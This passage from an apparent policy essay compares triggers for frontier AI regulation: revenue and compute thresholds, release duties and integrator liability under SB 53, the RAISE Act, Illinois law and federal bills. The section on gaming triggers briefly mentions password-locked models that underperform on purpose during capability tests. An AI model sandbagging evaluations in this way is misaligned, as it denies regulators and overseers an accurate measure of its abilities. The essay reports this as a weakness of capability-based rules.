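That extra word protects academics who study how a model works, but it also gives developers a reason to label a public release as research. The text limits this somewhat. Its reference to researching "the frontier model" fits someone who studies the model itself better than a chemist who uses it to study proteins. Research must also be the primary purpose, which is hard to claim for a download page open to everyone.

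The three states' laws cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the student and the university have no duties under them. Release triggers some duties for the developers of such models, while others apply whether or not they release anything.

SB 315 takes effect in stages, starting with a filing duty on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act takes effect the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

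### The $500 million threshold

All three laws reserve their main duties for "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In California, the duties divide as follows:

| Duty under SB 53 | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when deploying a new model | Yes | Yes |
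| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that, in one incident, a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Examples include helping someone build a biological weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

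The revenue threshold brings a commercial test back into a law that otherwise ignores price. It fits the company in the first test case because the company's other income counts, even though the model earns nothing. The laboratory's model is also above the compute threshold, but the laboratory would owe only the basic duties even if it posted the weights for the whole world.

The basic transparency report requires little information about safety. A developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any conditions on use. The laboratory could truthfully complete the report without testing whether its model helps people make weapons. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this a "less stringent transparency report" for developers that earn less than $500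 million.

Enforcement is also weaker for small developers. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the penalty clause names only large developers. The equivalent clause in the engrossed Illinois bill also names only large developers. That version is the text the first chamber passed, and it predates the final Act.

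Revenue is also a poor measure of who can afford safety work. The start-up has $5 billion to spend but no revenue, so it escapes the main duties. A company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. But a private university with a hospital may take in more than $500 million from students and patients. If it trained a large enough model, it would have the full duties in California, even with a small research budget.

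New York's original test would have been better at covering the laboratory. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Training the laboratory's model would take about 104 million hours on a chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $208 million, more than twice the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

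Supporters of the revenue test can reply that the companies with the most advanced models mostly earn far more than $500 million, and that smaller firms can't afford the same paperwork. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening companies that are not developing the most advanced models. But they also found that smaller companies' models may pose "significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may be needed then.

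### Training compute and capability

A law could instead apply to every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, including free models, regardless of what the developer earns from the model or does with it. Developers usually know before training whether they will exceed the threshold. This trigger would cover laboratories and start-ups but not students or universities.

The number of covered models will grow as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold may eventually cover ordinary university projects, while better training methods may produce dangerous models that fall below it.

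Someone therefore has to keep the threshold up to date. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let an official raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would help universities and small firms as computing gets cheaper, but it would not bring dangerous small models under the law.

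An opponent of the Illinois bill, quoted in CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, argued that smaller companies building on open-source models typically fall within the "frontier" definition. This seems wrong for California and New York, where a frontier developer is one that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. A firm that spends 10^22 operations adapting the company's model hasn't done that. The Illinois law is less clear, because it omits those words and counts the original training run towards the model's total.

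A capability trigger would address danger more directly, for example by covering any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. But developers would have to test a model to learn whether the law applies to it. A student can't run a biological weapons evaluation, and requiring one would place the heaviest burden on people with harmless projects. Capability tests therefore work better as a second step, after a simple threshold has excluded small models.

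Legislators must also decide how to treat dangerous help that is already available elsewhere. California's SB 53 doesn't count information from a model if substantially the same information is publicly available, unless the only other source is another foundation model. A developer therefore can't defend a risky free release by pointing to a competitor's free model. The American export rule of January 2025 instead excluded closed models weaker than the best published one. California's approach seems better for safety law, because otherwise one careless release would excuse later ones.

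Tests based on compute or capability do not fit agents well. The student's agent adds nothing to any compute total, and its dangers depend largely on which accounts and tools its user connects. A law that covered only powerful models would leave most problems with agents to other rules.

### Duties for hosts and integrators

Companies that host free models or build products with them often have things the student lacks, such as an office, an income and a way to stop supply. A law could require repositories to check that each model has a basic safety report, and to remove a model once an authority finds it dangerous. It could also require companies to test any model they build into a product. EU law already makes manufacturers responsible for the free components in their products.

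The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would give injured people a similar second defendant. It calls anyone who uses or operates an AI system a deployer. If a court has no power over the developer, or the developer is insolvent, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. If a clinic used the free insulin program and the program's volunteer author had no money, the patient could recover from the clinic.

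The clinic could then demand that money from the volunteer, along with its legal costs. The EU's new liability directive does not let a manufacturer make such a claim against a hobbyist who wrote an open-source component. A legislature that wants integrators to protect volunteers should copy this rule.

Duties for intermediaries still leave gaps. When a user runs a downloaded model at home, there may be no integrator, and people can share weights without using a repository. Heavy fines could also lead a repository to remove any model that looks slightly risky, because it loses little by deleting a stranger's project. Limiting the repository's duties to checking for a report and acting on official notices would reduce the incentive to remove too much.

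### Duties before release

Because nobody can recall open weights once people have copied them, tests and safeguards do much more good before release than after it.

New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but not the model's safety. Safety information comes in the transparency report, which a developer may publish "before, or concurrently with" the model. If the report and a free model come out together, people can download the model before anyone has had a chance to object.

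The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) goes much further. The bill, by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. The duty covers anyone who takes steps to start training such a system for use in commerce. Nobody could deploy a system without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

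The bill defines deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", so it expressly covers free release. It also has no revenue test, so the laboratory would have the same duties as the company. The start-up would probably have them too, although it could argue that a system for its own staff is not for use in commerce.

The bill does not require a model to pass any test, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every one. The bill's daily fine is also hard to apply to open weights. If a developer releases weights without complying and takes down the download page the next day, a court would have to decide whether the violation lasted one day or continues for as long as copies circulate. A fine based on the developer's spending on the model would avoid that problem.

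### Where the federal bills stand

Congress has not passed any of the three federal bills described here.

| Bill | Does it name open release? | Size test | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Not in its definitions or liability rules | None | Referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee, September 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Yes, in its definition of "deploy" | Training compute | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
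| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | It names the release of model weights | Training compute, plus revenue and spending for the main duties | Referred to two House committees, July 2026 |

The dates for the Senate bills come from *AI LEAD Act* (2025) and *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), both on wtfvote.us, and the date for the House bill comes from LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of 17 September 2026, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office also includes a compulsory AI evaluation programme.

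The AI LEAD Act would be the harshest of the three for volunteers, although its liability rules don't mention open source. It makes developers strictly liable for products that were defective at the time of "sale or distribution", and it counts people who write software for personal use as developers. The harms it covers include financial and reputational injury. If the student's agent had a defect that made it email a client's secrets to a competitor, she could be liable even if she had taken every possible care.

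The bill would also weaken two of the usual defences for free software. It bars terms that unreasonably limit liability, which would probably invalidate the disclaimer in the MIT licence. It also protects developers from claims about harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, but not if the developer authorised or reasonably anticipated the change. An open-source licence authorises changes in advance, so developers who use one would find this protection harder to rely on than developers who restrict changes.

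The FRONTIER Act follows the state laws more closely. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill to set one national standard and focus on "the largest developers", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Obernolte's office. The bill defines deployment much as California does, but adds that the model must be available "in interstate or foreign commerce". That wording could revive George Hotz's argument that a gift isn't commerce, although courts have read similar words broadly.

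The bill counts releasing an existing model's weights as a substantial modification if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This rule makes sense when a company first offers a model through a website and later posts the weights, because people who download the weights can remove the filters.

To count as a large developer under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous 36 months. Spending is a better measure of resources than revenue alone, but the bill requires both. The start-up could spend its whole $5 billion and still not count as a large developer, because it has no revenue.

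Another proposal could make a state law's survival depend on what triggers its duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. A duty to publish a report on release would probably survive, but a duty that begins with training, or that concerns a model only its developer uses, would be more likely to be overridden.

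### Objections

If every release triggered a legal duty, millions of small projects would have one, and many volunteers might stop sharing harmless code. A compute or spending threshold would mostly address this concern by exempting small projects. For developers above the threshold, SB 53 reduces the work of basic reporting by accepting a model card, a document describing the model that developers often publish anyway.

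A duty to get permission before publishing a model is the most likely to fail a free-speech challenge in an American court, as the 1990s encryption cases suggest. A duty to publish facts about a model is easier to defend, although a developer could object that it compels speech. The Risk Evaluation Act falls between the two. Officials couldn't refuse permission to a developer that cooperated, but the bill gives them no deadline for finishing their tests. A short deadline, after which the developer may publish, would make the bill easier to defend.

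Pre-release duties might hurt open research by leaving only large companies able to publish powerful models. Outside researchers could then study only what those companies let them see, and a few firms would have more control over the technology. This objection is strong if legislators apply the duties to ordinary academic models, but much weaker if the duties cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which few universities can produce.

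New York exempts colleges and universities from the RAISE Act when they do academic research on AI models, but only those "in New York state". If the university in Boston crossed the threshold and posted its weights online, New Yorkers could use the model and the Act could apply. An exemption based on the type of work would be fairer than one based on the university's location. But any research exemption could cover dangerous models, which are no safer when a university releases them.

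Duties that apply before release can work even though published weights can't be recalled, because a developer can still decide not to publish, or can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data first. Opponents argue that rules for open weights are pointless because copies keep circulating whatever the law requires, including copies from countries with no such rules. This is a good objection to duties that start only after release. Foreign releases do limit what one country can achieve, but a rule that prevents some dangerous releases is still useful.

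Incident reporting is still useful after people have copied the weights, but it works less well for open weights than for hosted models, because a developer who can't see how people use the model may never learn that it has caused harm.

### Which trigger is hardest to game?

Yew and colleagues study how companies might follow the words of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose, which they call "avoision", combining avoidance and evasion. Companies have a considerable incentive to do this, since the paper cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems. The examples are mostly predictions, because the Act was too new in 2025 for much evidence of actual avoidance. The paper draws on older cases, such as seed producers who got around EU rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that the legal definition didn't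 cover.

A commercial trigger looks easiest to game, because a company can change how it earns money without changing the model. Yew and colleagues also warn of companies that claim an open-source exemption while withholding important parts of a model, or that release a model most people can't afford to run.

The revenue threshold in the state laws has a similar weakness. If the company gave a foundation money and chips to train a model, the foundation would be the developer, and its revenue might stay below $500 million. The company's revenue would count only if one of the two controlled the other or the same people controlled both. The company would not avoid the laws by training the model itself and giving it to the foundation to publish, because it would still be the developer and handing over the weights would itself be deployment.

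Compute thresholds are only slightly harder to avoid. Yew and colleagues suggest that developers could train smaller models that perform as well as larger ones, distil a small model from a large one, or spread training across so many machines that nobody can measure the total. New York's original law covered some distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq, but the amended version has no such rule.

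Two companies could also divide the training. If one used 8 × 10^25 operations and the other continued with 6 × 10^25, the total of 1.4 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold. In California, each company could argue that it had not itself used enough computing power to be a frontier developer. The wording that creates this gap also protects small firms that adapt open models. A rule that counted the combined computing power of companies acting together would close most of the gap.

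Capability tests give developers a reason to choose easy benchmarks or make a model perform badly on purpose. Yew and colleagues cite research in which a password determined how well a fine-tuned model performed on a test. They recommend requiring independent third parties to assess risks, which would make both practices harder.

Duties for integrators encourage companies to blame each other. A developer can describe a model's intended uses so narrowly that every real use becomes someone else's responsibility. A company that builds on the model can change the model's behaviour with written instructions instead of further training, then deny having modified it. Pre-release duties would encourage companies to call their work research for as long as possible, although that is harder if the duties begin with a large training run.

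Release is probably the hardest trigger to evade for models that reach the public, because anyone can see a download page and the developer can't hide it without losing the users it wants. Private sharing is less visible, so a regulator would depend more on whistleblowers and recipients to learn of it.

The main way around a release trigger is to keep the model inside the company. Yew and colleagues describe firms that put a human between an AI system and the people it affects. The start-up could have its staff use the model to write legal advice and sell that advice under their own names. No outsider would have access to the model, so the start-up would not have deployed it, even though clients relied on its output. The EU's AI Act arguably covers some risks from internal use. California's SB 53 also covers some, but its main rules on internal use would not apply until the start-up earned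 more than $500 million.

The best design is probably a release trigger combined with a training-cost threshold that counts donated computing at its market price. The student and the university would fall below a threshold of $100 million, while the company and the laboratory would have to test their models before giving them to anyone else. Covering the start-up would require a separate rule for internal use, with the same threshold, that applies from the start of training.
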